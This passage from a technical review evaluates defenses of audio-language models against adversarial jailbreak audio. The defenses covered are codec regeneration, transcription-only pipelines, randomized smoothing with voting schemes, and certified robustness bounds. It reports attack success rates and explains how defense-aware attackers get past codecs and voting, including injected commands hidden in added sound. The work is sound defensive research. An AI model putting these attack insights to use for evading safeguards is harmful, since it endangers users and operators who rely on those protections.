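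When the attacker didn't know about the defense, the neural codecs clearly beat MP3 and Opus, which made wav2vec 2.0 less accurate than it was with no defense. A medium number of codebooks often worked best, because using very few damaged the speech and using very many let the attack through.

The neural codecs also seem to withstand an attacker who knows about them and approximates the gradient, but this is probably because the approximation failed. It treats the codec as if it changed nothing and ignores how the codec chooses its codes. Knowing about a defense shouldn't make an attack weaker, yet with EnCodec the aware attacker caused a 7.1% error rate, less than the 10.5% caused by an unaware attacker whose perturbation was limited to a fifth of the amplitude. Prescott and colleagues confirmed that the aware attacker made little progress during optimization.

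The researchers then built a better attack, which replaces each choice of the nearest code with a weighted average of nearby codes so that the attacker can compute a useful gradient. When tested on the real codec, this attack caused substantially more errors with few or a medium number of codebooks, and the advantage of a medium number largely disappeared. A defender who had chosen a medium number from the earlier results would have relied on a benefit that depended on a weak attack. Even the better attack isn't a worst case, because they didn't tune it for each codec. Attackers can also build perturbations directly in a codec's internal representation, as *Codec-Robust Attacks on Audio LLMs* does.

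Codecs did less well in Bai and colleagues' speaker verification tests. Against the same unaware attacker, equal error rates were 8.7% to 18.9% with three neural codecs and 3.8% with plain noise. A codec may blur the features that distinguish voices, which matters less for recognizing words, so the speech recognition results are probably more relevant to jailbreak defense.

### Applying these results to audio-language models

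*A Survey of Large Audio Language Models* (2026) describes work on defending these models as nascent, and little of that work examines regeneration. The best direct evidence is Sadasivan and colleagues' test of EnCodec, which used one noise clip and one target phrase. In *AudioJailbreak*, Chen and colleagues tested only conventional codecs and noise addition.

Regeneration might protect a language model better or worse than it protects a classifier. It could work better because the defender doesn't need to restore a correct answer. If the request was harmful, a refusal or a harmless misunderstanding is enough. The speaker's identity doesn't need to be preserved either, so the defender can alter the voice more than a speaker verification system would allow.

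A language model, however, has an enormous number of possible outputs, compared with a digit classifier's ten. Chen and colleagues suggest that this may be why even weakened perturbations still changed the replies in their tests. A regenerator might also preserve perturbations that resemble speech to an encoder, like some of those that Gupta and colleagues studied, or even make the sentences hidden in them clearer. But those perturbations sounded like noise to people, so a regenerator trained on natural waveforms might remove them. Nobody appears to have tested which happens.

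Regeneration also changes the voice, which can affect whether a model refuses, so it should be tested on unaltered harmful requests, just as added noise should. For optimized attacks, the results from vocoders and codecs show that the attacker needs a good gradient through the regenerator. A simple check is to compare an attacker who knows about the defense with one who doesn't. If the attacker who knows does worse, the test is flawed and doesn't show that the defense works.

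### Passing on only the text

The most drastic form of regeneration is to transcribe the recording and send only the transcript to a language model. This would remove the stealthy perturbations of Gupta and colleagues, which left the transcripts correct. It should also help against changes of accent, speed or pitch, which other forms of cleaning can't undo, because every variant of a request should produce roughly the same transcript.

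Giving the model a transcript may also make its safety training more effective, because the model learned to refuse harmful requests in text. Peng and colleagues found that refusals learned from text carry over poorly to speech in models with continuous encoders. Converting the transcript back into synthetic speech for an audio-language model would lose this advantage without removing anything more from the recording.

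A transcript preserves words, so harmful ones pass through unchanged. In tests by Feng and colleagues, ten open models gave harmful answers to 7.1% of harmful requests spoken plainly, without any attack. After transcription, the text model still has to refuse these requests by itself. Persuasive wording also passes through, including the stories that Yu and colleagues used, which often worked in writing too.

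An attacker can also target the recognizer. In the vocoder experiments described earlier, attacks made undefended recognizers output the attacker's chosen sentence almost word for word. This is a smaller problem when users attack their own sessions, because they could have spoken or typed the same sentence. It is serious when someone else adds the sound, because the injected command looks just like the user's own words. The command is still visible as text, so an operator can log it, filter it or show it to the user before acting on it.

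Transcription leaves the model with only the words. It can't tell a sincere remark from a sarcastic one, distinguish two people talking, or answer a question about a song or a strange engine noise. Some of the lost information is relevant to safety, since the right answer may be different if the speaker sounds frightened or sounds like a child. *AudioGuard* (2026) argues that reading written prompts aloud doesn't adequately test the risks specific to audio, and a text-only system can't detect risks that aren't in the words. These losses may be small for a service that only answers factual questions, but if people chose the service because it responds to more than words, transcription removes the main reason to use an audio-language model.

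## Combining answers from many randomly perturbed copies

With a single noisy copy, the outcome depends on one draw of noise. A perturbation may survive that draw by luck, or the noise itself may get the model to answer a question it would otherwise refuse. Randomized smoothing reduces the role of luck by basing the reply on many draws:

1. Make $n$ copies of the recording and add freshly drawn noise to each.
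2. Run the model on every copy.
3. Combine the $n$ answers by a fixed rule.
4. Return one reply.

Step 3 is the hard part. With a classifier, the defender can return the most common output, but a language model can word the same answer in many ways, so each wording may appear only once.

### Voting on sentences and on words

In *Sequential Randomized Smoothing for Adversarially Robust Speech Recognition*, Olivier and Raj found that with noise 15 dB below the speech, 100 noisy copies of one utterance typically gave 100 different transcripts, even with their most stable speech recognizers. Picking the most common transcript then amounts to picking one at random. The recognizer DeepSpeech 2 had a word error rate of 27% both with one noisy copy and with a vote over 100. With twice as much noise, voting raised the error rate from 63% to 69%. Replies to a question vary even more than transcripts,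 because they have no single correct wording.

Olivier and Raj voted on words instead, using an existing algorithm called ROVER. It starts from one transcript and aligns each of the others with it, using word timings and the fewest possible insertions, deletions and substitutions. At each position it keeps the most frequent word, or no word if that is most frequent. Suppose three copies give "turn off the kitchen light", "turn of the kitchen light" and "turn off the chicken light". No two transcripts match, but the word vote returns the first one. With 16 copies, ROVER lowered the two error rates above to 20% and 50%. Using 32 copies brought no further improvement.

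The vote helped much less against attacks. The table gives word error rates for DeepSpeech 2 on 100 recordings, with noise of standard deviation 0.01. The attacker knew about the defense and tried to cause as many errors as possible at a given signal-to-perturbation ratio. The last column gives the ratio needed by a different attack, which makes the recognizer output a chosen sentence. A lower ratio means the defense forced the attacker to use a louder perturbation.

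| Defense | No attack | Attack at 35 dB | Attack at 25 dB | Attack at 20 dB | Chosen sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | 63% | 100% | 100% | 27 dB |
| Noise, then speech enhancement, one copy | 23% | 35% | 60% | 71% | 10 dB |
| The same with 16 copies and ROVER | 20% | 34% | 60% | 70% | 10 dB |
| Noise, recognizer trained on noisy speech, one copy | 11% | 30% | 57% | 82% | 14 dB |
| The same with 16 copies and ROVER | 9% | 31% | 59% | 81% | 14 dB |

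Nearly all the protection comes from the noise and from helping the recognizer handle it. Voting mostly offsets some of the damage the noise does to recognition of ordinary speech. With twice as much noise, voting helped by up to 9 points under attack, but it never changed how loud the chosen-sentence attack had to be to succeed.

Word voting can't combine replies to a question. Two good answers may make the same points in different orders, and splicing them together could produce a statement that neither contains. ROVER is therefore useful only if the system transcribes the recording first and sends the text to a language model.

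### Voting at each token

The defender can combine the copies' predictions token by token to write a single reply, which avoids comparing finished answers. *Smoothed Embeddings for Robust Language Models* (Hase, Rashid and colleagues, 2025) does this for text models with a method called RESTA, which makes ten copies of the prompt and adds noise to the embeddings of the user's words in each. The model predicts the next token from each copy, and RESTA appends the most common prediction to all ten copies before the next vote. After 20 tokens the voting stops, and the model finishes the reply from the original prompt without noise. This assumes that a reply that begins as a refusal will continue as one.

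Hase and colleagues tested RESTA on Vicuna-13B, an open text model. It cut the success rate of GCG, an attack that appends an optimized string of characters to the request, from 94% to 9%, or to 2% with more noise. The success rate of PAIR, in which another language model writes persuasive prompts, fell only from 84% to 50%, or to 30% with more noise. The token vote doesn't account for all of the improvement. When they kept the vote but replaced the noise with random character edits, GCG still succeeded 44% of the time in the configuration they chose to report.

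In an audio-language model, a defender could add noise to the audio encoder's output vectors, or to the waveform, and vote on tokens in the same way. Nobody seems to have tested this. The method requires control over how the model generates each token, which customers of a hosted model rarely have.

Token voting could also outvote a majority of copies that would refuse, because models begin refusals in different ways. If four of ten copies produce "Sure" as the first token, three produce "I" (as in "I can't help") and three produce "Sorry", then "Sure" wins even though six copies were about to refuse. All ten copies then continue from "Sure".

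### Voting on whether to refuse

Another approach labels each answer as a jailbreak or not and takes a majority vote. Robey, Wong and colleagues introduced it for text in *SmoothLLM* (2023), which changes random characters in each copy of a prompt and uses an automatic judge to label the replies. If more than half are jailbreaks, the system returns one of those. Otherwise it returns one of the other replies, chosen at random. With more than six copies and the most effective type of edit, the GCG attack succeeded less than 1% of the time, compared with 98% on Vicuna and 51% on Llama 2 without the defense. An audio version would keep the vote and replace the character edits with noise.

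Changing characters makes ordinary prompts harder to understand, so *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (Ji, Hou and colleagues, 2024) has the language model rewrite each copy, for example by correcting its spelling, summarizing it or translating it. *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (Lin, Niu and colleagues, 2026) damages each copy, then repairs it with such a rewrite. The closest equivalent for audio is to add noise to each copy and then regenerate the speech.

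How much the defense needs a vote depends on what the judge checks. Robey and colleagues use a judge that checks whether a reply is a jailbreak, while Ji and colleagues use one that checks only whether the model refused. If a judge can reliably recognize harmful replies, the defender hardly needs a vote, because the system can withhold whatever the judge flags. A refusal judge is easier to build but can't distinguish a harmful answer from a helpful one, so the defense has to rely on the vote and assume that the model will refuse most noisy copies of a harmful request.

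The defender must also choose which reply to return. Even a reply from the winning side was made to a noisy recording, so the model may have misheard the question. Lin and colleagues return one of the refusals if refusal wins, and otherwise have the model answer the original question. In their formulas, the original question excludes the attacker's additions. A deployed system wouldn't have that clean version, so it would have to use the recording as received.

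Answering from the original recording gives ordinary users better answers. It adds little risk when users attack their own sessions, because the original is used only after most copies have complied. It is risky if someone else added the adversarial sound. Suppose the added sound makes the model answer a harmless question with an insult. The noisy copies all get normal answers, so the system votes to comply and then answers from the original, the only recording in which the attack still works. RESTA has a similar weakness after its first 20 tokens.

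### Grouping similar answers

*SmoothGuard*, by Su, Huang and colleagues, chooses an answer without a judge. It converts each answer into a vector with RoBERTa, a small language model, so that answers with similar meanings should lie close together. The k-means algorithm then divides the answers into two groups, and SmoothGuard returns the answer nearest the center of the larger one. This assumes that the attack affects a minority of the copies and that their answers end up in the smaller group.

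SmoothGuard's description allows for adding noise to "the waveform or spectrogram", but the researchers left audio tests to future work. The survey by Feng and colleagues lists SmoothGuard next to Peri and colleagues' noise defense as a way to purify audio, so a reader could easily mistake it for a tested audio defense. The choice between waveform and spectrogram also matters because the two give different kinds of robustness, according to *Representation Matters in Randomized Smoothing for Audio Classification* (2026).

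For the image tests, the researchers optimized one adversarial image for each model and paired it with written harmful requests. They combined nine noisy copies, with noise of standard deviation 0.1, and one copy without noise. These are the attack success rates:

| Category of request | LLaVA-1.5-7B, undefended | LLaVA-1.5-7B, SmoothGuard | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, undefended | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, SmoothGuard |
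|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illegal activity | 58.8% | 28.9% | 4.1% | 0% |
| Hate speech | 29.5% | 14.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Malware | 34.1% | 27.3% | 9.1% | 6.8% |
| Physical harm | 52.1% | 29.9% | 4.2% | 1.4% |
| Economic harm | 9.8% | 1.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Fraud | 51.3% | 16.9% | 1.3% | 0% |
| Sexual content | 54.1% | 45.9% | 5.5% | 4.6% |
| Average | 41.4% | 23.5% | 3.5% | 1.8% |

The defense roughly halved the attack's success rate, but LLaVA still gave harmful answers to almost a quarter of the requests. The attack hardly worked on Qwen even without the defense, so we can't learn much about the defense from those columns. In a separate test on some of the categories, the success rate was 59% without noise, 31% with noise of 0.1 and 26% with 0.3. Adding more noise than that didn't consistently lower the rate further.

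Performance on ordinary tasks changed little at a noise level of 0.1. On questions about which objects a picture contains, Qwen became slightly more accurate and LLaVA slightly less. Qwen's accuracy was highest between 0.1 and 0.2 and declined gradually above 0.3.

The experiments don't include a test with just one noisy copy, so they can't separate the effect of combining answers from the effect of noise. They also don't test an attacker who expects the defense.

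Grouping has one advantage over a refusal vote if the noise causes mishearings. Suppose the model mistakes "laundering" for "lending" in two of ten copies. A refusal vote may return an answer about lending, but grouping would probably discard that answer because it favors a typical one. However, k-means always makes two groups, even if the answers fall naturally into one or five. It could also divide them by length or topic and put refusals and harmful answers in the same group. The researchers describe their vote as sensitive to sentiment, but none of the steps they define measures sentiment.

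### Jailbreak results on an audio model

The only results so far for smoothing against audio jailbreaks seem to come from *Psychoacoustically Aligned Latent Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness of Full-Duplex Speech-to-Speech Dialogue Models* (Shamsaie and Modarressi, 2026), which compares smoothing with its own defense. The tests used a 7-billion-parameter model that listens and speaks at the same time. The attacker knew about each defense and played a three-second sound before the spoken request. This sound contained a perturbation quiet enough to be masked by the rest of the sound. Across 520 harmful requests, input smoothing reduced attack success from 76% to 24%. It also reduced the success rate from 92% to 29% for attacks that forced a chosen reply, and from 88% to 26% for attacks that silenced the model.

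This is encouraging, especially since the attacker could prepare for the defense. But Shamsaie and Modarressi don't give the number of copies or the voting rule, so their result only supports smoothing in general. They also didn't report results for a single noisy copy for comparison. A louder attack might do better. The defended model spoke less naturally and was worse at taking turns, so smoothing also harms ordinary conversation.

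### When a majority helps and when it hurts

Let $p$ be the chance that one noisy copy of a recording gets a harmful answer. If the copies are independent, the chance that more than half of $n$ copies do is

$$\sum_{k=\lfloor n/2 \rfloor + 1}^{n} \binom{n}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{n-k}.$$

With 11 copies, a harmful majority needs at least six harmful answers. At $p = 0.2$, the probabilities of exactly 6, 7 and 8 harmful answers are 0.97%, 0.17% and 0.02%, and the rest are negligible, so the probability of a harmful majority is about 1.2%. The table shows how this changes with $p$ and $n$.

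| Chance per copy | 1 copy | 3 copies | 11 copies | 21 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 10.4% | 1.2% | 0.1% |
| 40% | 40% | 35.2% | 24.7% | 17.4% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 60% | 64.8% | 75.3% | 82.6% |

Majority voting makes the more likely outcome even more likely. If each copy independently produces a harmful answer with probability $p = 0.6$, a majority of 11 copies will be harmful about 75% of the time, which is worse than a single pass, and adding more copies raises that rate further. Voting therefore can't make up for noise that fails to disrupt the attack in more than half of the copies, so an attacker only needs to raise $p$ above one half.

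Independence is a reasonable assumption for a single recording if the defender draws new noise for each copy and the model generates each answer separately. The copies then behave like repeated flips of the same biased coin, which is the assumption Robey and colleagues use to derive the formula. Reusing noise or a random seed breaks this assumption because the copies then tend to fail together.

The formula is misleading if $p$ is an average over a test set, because each recording has its own $p$. Suppose 20% of all noisy copies get harmful answers. If every recording has a 20% chance of getting a harmful answer on each copy, a majority vote over 11 copies reduces the attack success rate to 1.2%. If one recording in five jailbreaks the model on every copy and the others never do, voting leaves the rate at 20%. Published success rates don't distinguish these cases. A defender can distinguish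 them by running each attacked recording with many draws of noise and measuring its success rate separately.

Voting has also made a text model less safe. Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026), in *Breaking the Assumptions*, tested SmoothLLM with ten copies on 100 fluent jailbreak prompts, mostly role-play and similar framings. Attack success on one model, Phi-4, rose from 24% to 38%. Averaged over six models, it rose from 13.3% to 15.2% with SmoothLLM and to 16.0% with semantic smoothing. Some of the increase on Phi-4 may be chance, since it is the largest among 30 comparisons between a defended and an undefended model. Pratap and colleagues also didn't test one edited copy on its own, so the edits rather than the vote may have caused the increase. Either way, perturbing the input had little effect on attacks that rely on the meaning of the words, so combining the answers didn't help.

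### Choosing the noise level and the number of copies

The defender should set the noise level first, because it determines whether the model refuses more or less than half of a recording's noisy copies. Voting may allow louder noise than a single copy does. In Olivier and Raj's tests, DeepSpeech 2 trained on noisy speech had an error rate on ordinary speech of 11% with one copy at a standard deviation of 0.01, and 12% with 16 copies at 0.02. With the louder noise, an attack designed to produce a chosen sentence needed twice the amplitude, which lowered the ratio of speech to attack from 14 dB to 8 dB. A refusal vote may not allow louder noise, because it returns the reply to one noisy copy and doesn't correct mishearings.

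Values from image research don't carry over. Noise of 0.1, SmoothGuard's default, would have twice the amplitude of speech whose typical level is 0.05.

Lin and colleagues give a condition for choosing $n$. If each copy leads to a refusal with probability $\alpha$, the vote fails at most a fraction $\epsilon$ of the time whenever

$$\alpha \ge \frac{1}{2} + \sqrt{\frac{1}{2n}\ln\frac{1}{\epsilon}}.$$

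For 11 copies and a failure rate of 5%, this cautious condition requires a refusal rate of 87% per copy, while the exact formula above requires only about 73%. With 100 copies, the rate required by the cautious condition falls to 62%. With more copies, the defender can therefore use noise that disrupts the attack less reliably, but no number of copies is enough if $\alpha$ is below one half.

Most of the systems above use 10 to 16 copies. Each copy needs its own run of the model, but the system can do these runs in parallel. If it does them one after another, it can stop as soon as one side has a majority.

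A refusal vote shouldn't include an unperturbed copy. SmoothGuard includes one to preserve the quality of ordinary answers, but under attack it is the copy most likely to get a harmful answer. If ten perturbed copies each have an independent 20% chance of getting a harmful answer, and a tie counts as a refusal, the vote fails 0.6% of the time. If the original recording replaces one of those copies and always gets a harmful answer, the failure rate rises to 2.0%.

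### Thresholds and ties

The system could comply when the model complies on a simple majority of the 11 copies, or it could require 9 or all 11. The next table compares these rules for attacks that have a 20% or 60% chance of succeeding on each copy, and for a harmless question that the model wrongly refuses on 10% of noisy copies.

| Copies that must comply | Attack succeeds, 20% per copy | Attack succeeds, 60% per copy | Harmless question refused |
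|---|---|---|---|
| 6 of 11 | 1.2% | 75.3% | 0.03% |
| 9 of 11 | under 0.01% | 11.9% | 9.0% |
| 11 of 11 | under 0.01% | 0.4% | 68.6% |

A stricter threshold can stop an attack that would succeed under a simple majority vote, but it also quickly raises the refusal rate on harmless requests. The model's existing refusals limit how far the defender can tighten the threshold. Feng and colleagues found that open models refuse some harmless spoken requests even without added noise.

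Robey and colleagues tried the strictest setting, which counts a prompt as a jailbreak only if every copy is jailbroken. If at least one copy was not jailbroken, they returned the model's reply to the unmodified prompt, to keep ordinary answers accurate. Taken literally, that rule would restore any attack that the character edits had disrupted, although they report about the same protection as before. A defender using a refusal vote should return the reply to the original recording only after a vote to comply.

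An even number of copies can produce a tie. If each of ten copies has a 20% chance of giving a harmful answer, exactly five do so 2.6% of the time. A system that answers on a tie fails 3.3% of the time, compared with 0.6% for one that refuses. Both SmoothLLM and the method of Lin and colleagues resolve ties in favor of safety. SmoothGuard uses ten answers and has no rule for two groups of five. An odd number of copies prevents ties in a yes-or-no vote, but not in a token vote, where three or more proposals can tie for first place.

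Tie rules can also make a small number of copies look surprisingly effective. With two copies, SmoothLLM returns a jailbreak only if both are jailbroken. GCG then succeeded on 14% to 40% of requests against Vicuna, depending on the type of edit, compared with 98% without a defense. Robey and colleagues present this drop as the benefit of one extra query, but the baseline is an unedited prompt, so the drop combines the effects of the edits, the second copy and the tie rule.

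### Errors of the judge

The simplest refusal judge searches for phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot" and counts every other reply as compliance. No list of phrases covers all refusals, so Ji and colleagues used a language model as the judge instead. Several common judges also count confused replies as jailbreaks. When Robey and colleagues edited prompts heavily, the model often replied that the question was a series of unrelated words. With only a few copies, heavier editing could therefore raise the measured attack success rate. Noisy audio would cause similar mistakes whenever the model mishears a harmful request and gives a harmless answer to something else.

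Dedicated safety models make errors too. Hase and colleagues ran Llama Guard 3, a model that classifies conversations as safe or unsafe, on stored text attacks and the replies to them. It caught nearly all the successful GCG attacks but missed 14 of 69 successful PAIR attacks. It also flagged 36 of 54 replies to failed attacks. In a vote, a judge like this would count many refusals as jailbreaks.

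Jailbreaks that the judge misses are especially harmful when the system returns a random reply from the side that wins the vote. Suppose that each of 11 copies has a 20% chance of giving a harmful answer, and that the judge wrongly labels one harmful answer in ten as a refusal. About 2.4% of the replies labeled as refusals are harmful, and the system can pick one of them when refusal wins. The judge's errors raise the overall failure rate from 1.2% to about 3.1%. Returning a standard refusal message whenever refusal wins removes this risk.

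Using more copies won't correct a mistake that the judge makes every time. If the judge doesn't recognize the model's usual refusal phrase, it will mislabel the replies to most of the copies. The defender should therefore test the judge on the model's replies to noisy recordings, including confused replies, before relying on the vote. If the model replies only in speech, transcription errors will add to the judge's own.

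## What smoothing can guarantee

Randomized smoothing comes with a mathematical guarantee that covers every perturbation up to a certain size, whereas experiments cover only the attacks somebody has tried. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) proved the standard version in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, while working on image classifiers. Their theorem holds for any classifier, so it also applies to an audio-language model combined with a judge that labels each reply harmful or harmless. For speech, however, the guarantee covers only very quiet perturbations.

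### The theorem and why it holds

Suppose that a defender adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ to every sample, and that one noisy copy of a recording gets a harmful answer with probability $q$. An attacker then adds a perturbation of L2 size $r$. The probability of a harmful answer can rise to at most

$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(q) + \frac{r}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below $z$. For example, $\Phi(0)$ is 50% and $\Phi(-2.33)$ is 1%.

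The noisy copies of the original recording form a cloud around it, and the copies of the attacked recording form an identical cloud a distance $r$ away. If $r$ is small compared with $\sigma$, the clouds mostly overlap. The model receives only a point from one of the clouds, so its behavior can't differ much between them. The exact limit comes from finding the worst possible model:

1. The clouds differ only along the direction of the perturbation. Position along that line follows a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, centered on 0 before the attack and on $r$ after it.
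2. The worst model gives its harmful answers where the shift makes copies most more likely, which is at the far end of the line. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a result from statistical testing, proves that no other choice is worse.
3. Those answers must have probability $q$ before the attack, so they start at the point $-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(q)$.
4. After the shift, the probability of landing beyond that point is the expression above.

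This worst-case model has a flat boundary between refusing and complying. Real models probably don't have one, but Cohen and colleagues proved that improving the limit requires knowing more about the model than $q$.

A majority vote over unlimited copies stays harmless as long as the probability is below one half. Setting the expression to one half and solving for $r$ gives the certified radius:

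$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(1-q).$$

The radius is $2.33\sigma$ if $q$ is 1% and $1.28\sigma$ if $q$ is 10%. If $q$ is 50% or more, there is no radius.

### A worked case for speech

Five seconds of 16 kHz audio has $M = 80{,}000$ samples. If the speech is $A$ decibels above the attack and $N$ decibels above the noise, then

$$\frac{r}{\sigma} = \sqrt{M}\cdot 10^{-(A-N)/20}.$$

With noise at 24 dB and an attack at 66 dB, this is 283 × 0.00794, or about 2.25. If 1% of noisy copies got harmful answers before the attack, the attack can raise that share to at most $\Phi(-2.33 + 2.25)$, or about 47%. The table gives this limit for other attacks, with noise still at 24 dB.

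| Signal-to-perturbation ratio | $r/\sigma$ | Limit if $q$ is 1% | Limit if $q$ is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 dB | 0.45 | 3% | 0.4% |
| 68 dB | 1.8 | 29% | 10% |
| 66 dB | 2.25 | 47% | 20% |
| 62 dB | 3.6 | 89% | 68% |
| 10 dB | 1,418 | 100% | 100% |

Peri and colleagues' attacks on undefended models averaged 62 to 68 dB, and noise at 24 dB cut their success rate to 2.5% or less. The theorem allows far higher rates because it covers the best possible perturbation of that size, while those attackers hadn't prepared for the noise. The attacker who did prepare used a perturbation at 10 dB, which is too loud for the theorem to give a useful guarantee. To certify a majority vote against it with $q$ still at 1%, the defender would need noise with about 38 times the amplitude of the speech, which would make the question unintelligible.

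Voting over a realistic number of copies protects less than the certified radius suggests. At 66 dB, each copy has at most a 47% chance of being wrong, so a majority vote over unlimited copies would always be right. But a vote over 11 copies could still be wrong up to 41% of the time, and a vote over 1,001 copies up to 2% of the time.

Longer recordings have weaker guarantees in decibels, because the guarantee limits a perturbation's total size, and at the same decibel ratio that size grows with length. Doubling the length makes the loudest certified attack 3 dB quieter. Cohen and colleagues argue that higher-resolution images can tolerate more noise per pixel, which makes up for the extra pixels. A longer question can't tolerate more noise in this way, because its extra samples contain new words that the model also has to understand.

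*Representation Matters in Randomized Smoothing for Audio Classification* shows the effect of length in two classifiers, one for one-second spoken keywords and one for five-second environmental sounds. With the same noise, both had the same median certified radius, but it corresponded to a signal-to-perturbation ratio of 84 dB for the keywords and 91 dB for the environmental sounds. A fivefold difference in length predicts this 7 dB gap. With the loudest noise tested, the ratios were 66 and 73 dB.

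### The number of copies

Nobody can compute $q$ exactly for a large model, so the defender has to estimate it from a sample of noisy copies. Even if all $n$ copies get harmless answers, the true probability of a harmless answer could be slightly below 100%. With 99.9% confidence, it is at least $0.001^{1/n}$. Certifying 99% therefore takes

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.001}{\ln 0.99} \approx 687.3,$$

or 688 copies that all agree. If one of them disagrees, the number rises to 920. The next table shows the best possible result for different numbers of copies, using the five-second recording and noise at 24 dB.

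| Copies, all harmless | Certified harmless rate per copy | Certified radius | Loudest certified attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 53.4% | $0.08\sigma$ | 94.5 dB |
| 100 | 93.3% | $1.50\sigma$ | 69.5 dB |
| 688 | 99.0% | $2.33\sigma$ | 65.7 dB |
| 10,000 | 99.93% | $3.20\sigma$ | 62.9 dB |
| 100,000 | 99.993% | $3.81\sigma$ | 61.4 dB |

The defender can't certify anything at this confidence level with fewer than ten copies. Most voting defenses use 10 to 16, which is enough to return an answer but not to certify a useful radius. Going from 10,000 to 100,000 copies gains only 1.5 dB.

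The audio classifiers described above also reached this limit. Their median radius was $3.20\sigma$ at every noise level, the largest that 10,000 copies can certify. For at least half of the clips, the number of copies, rather than the classifier's errors, limited the guarantee.

Cohen and colleagues use one small set of copies to guess the majority verdict and a fresh, larger set to estimate a lower bound on its probability. Reusing the first set would bias the estimate. The procedure abstains unless the lower bound is above one half. A jailbreak defense could treat abstention as a refusal, but an attacker could then block someone else's question by adding sound that makes the vote close.

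### Conditions on the implementation

The theorem requires the same $\sigma$ for every input. Setting the noise from the measured level of the incoming speech breaks this condition, because the attacker's perturbation changes that level and therefore $\sigma$. One solution is to scale every recording to a standard level, then add noise of fixed strength. The certificate then applies to the scaled recording, so the defender has to work out how far a perturbation of the original could move the scaled version.

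Clipping the recording after adding noise doesn't invalidate the guarantee, because the theorem treats everything after the noise as part of the model. But clipping can make the model worse. In the classifier study, the system correctly recognized and certified 92% of keywords without clipping and 80% with it.

What the certificate covers depends on where the defender adds the noise. Noise on the log-mel spectrogram certifies small changes to that spectrogram, and the certified radius doesn't translate directly into a limit on waveform changes. On environmental sounds, the study certified 68.4% of clips with spectrogram noise and 65.5% with waveform noise, but the higher spectrogram figure doesn't mean better protection against someone who edits the waveform.

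### A guarantee for transcripts

A transcript isn't a yes-or-no event, but whether it stays close to a given sentence is. In *Sequential Randomized Smoothing for Adversarially Robust Speech Recognition*, Olivier and Raj use this to extend the theorem. Let $f$ be the speech recognizer, $\varepsilon$ the Gaussian noise, $s$ a fixed sentence and $k$ a limit on the word error rate measured against $s$. If

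$$\Pr\big[\text{WER}(f(x+\varepsilon),\, s) < k\big] \ge p > \tfrac{1}{2},$$

then for every perturbation $\delta$ with $\|\delta\|_2 < R$,

$$\Pr\big[\text{WER}(f(x+\delta+\varepsilon),\, s) < k\big] > \tfrac{1}{2}, \qquad R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \Phi^{-1}(1-p)\right) = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p).$$

Olivier and Raj take the sentence $s$ from their word vote over noisy copies, since a deployed system doesn't have the true transcript. Because $s$ may differ from what the speaker said, the proposition guarantees stability rather than accuracy. If the recognizer mishears the original, the guarantee keeps most transcripts close to the misheard sentence. It covers more than half of the noisy copies, but not necessarily all of them. A transcript can also stay within the limit while its most important word changes, as with "launder" and "lend".

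The guarantee is also much weaker than the measured results. For five seconds of speech with noise 14 dB below it, a $p$ of 99% would certify robustness only to attacks at least about 56 dB below the speech. In Olivier and Raj's experiments with roughly that level of noise, making their noise-trained recognizer output a chosen sentence required a perturbation only 14 dB below the speech. They didn't compute certificates, because each sentence would have needed tens of thousands of runs, which they considered infeasible on their hardware.

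### Certificates for generative and multimodal models

Researchers have certified jailbreak defenses for models that take images, but there seems to be no published equivalent for audio-language models. In *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025) added noise to adversarial images that accompanied harmful written requests. LLaVA 1.6 answered each noisy copy, and the language model Gemma 2 9B labeled the answers harmful or harmless. The certificate applies to the majority label, so it doesn't cover an answer that the system generates from the original input.

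On average, the certified radius with 100 copies was about half that with 10,000 copies, which fits the sampling table above. On four A100 processors, up to 50 copies took about 1.6 seconds, 100 took 2.8 seconds and 1,000 took 38 seconds. An operator might accept a delay of a few seconds for an occasional high-risk request, but not 38 seconds in a spoken conversation.

Seferis and colleagues also prove that an imperfect judge doesn't invalidate the certificate if it is wrong less than half the time. Their proof assumes that the judge mislabels harmful and harmless replies equally often, which may not be true of real judges. If 70% of a model's replies are harmful and the judge misses 30% of those but never flags a harmless reply, it will label 51% of all replies harmless. With enough copies, the defender will then certify the wrong verdict. A defender therefore needs to measure both error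 rates and correct for them.

The system can get a larger radius by blocking a request when far fewer than half of the copies look unsafe. If a copy triggers the safety filter with probability $p$ and the system blocks when $p$ exceeds a threshold $\tau$, the radius is $\sigma(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \Phi^{-1}(\tau))$. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a threshold of 0.0046% for a filter that checks images and text together. With $p$ at 99%, this raises the radius from $2.33\sigma$ to $6.24\sigma$. In the speech example, the loudest certified attack would go from 65.7 dB to 57.1 dB. But the system would block a harmless request if the filter flagged one noisy copy in 20,000.

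In that study, Delattre and colleagues mainly consider an attacker who changes two inputs at once, which matters for audio models that accept a written prompt alongside the sound. They prove that separate certificates for the two inputs don't guarantee protection against changes to both. They derive a joint certificate and test it on 400 pairs of images and text that were harmless separately but unsafe together. With an image change of L2 size 0.5 and up to three added text tokens, they could certify 38% of the cases they evaluated. With five or more added tokens, they could certify almost none, even if the image hardly changed. Certifying each pair took about 500 seconds on an H100 processor, or 156 seconds when they certified only the image.

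These certificates work by reducing a whole reply to one label. The survey *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) describes certification as best suited to single components, such as an image encoder, and as still difficult for a complete system, including how it combines its inputs and follows instructions.

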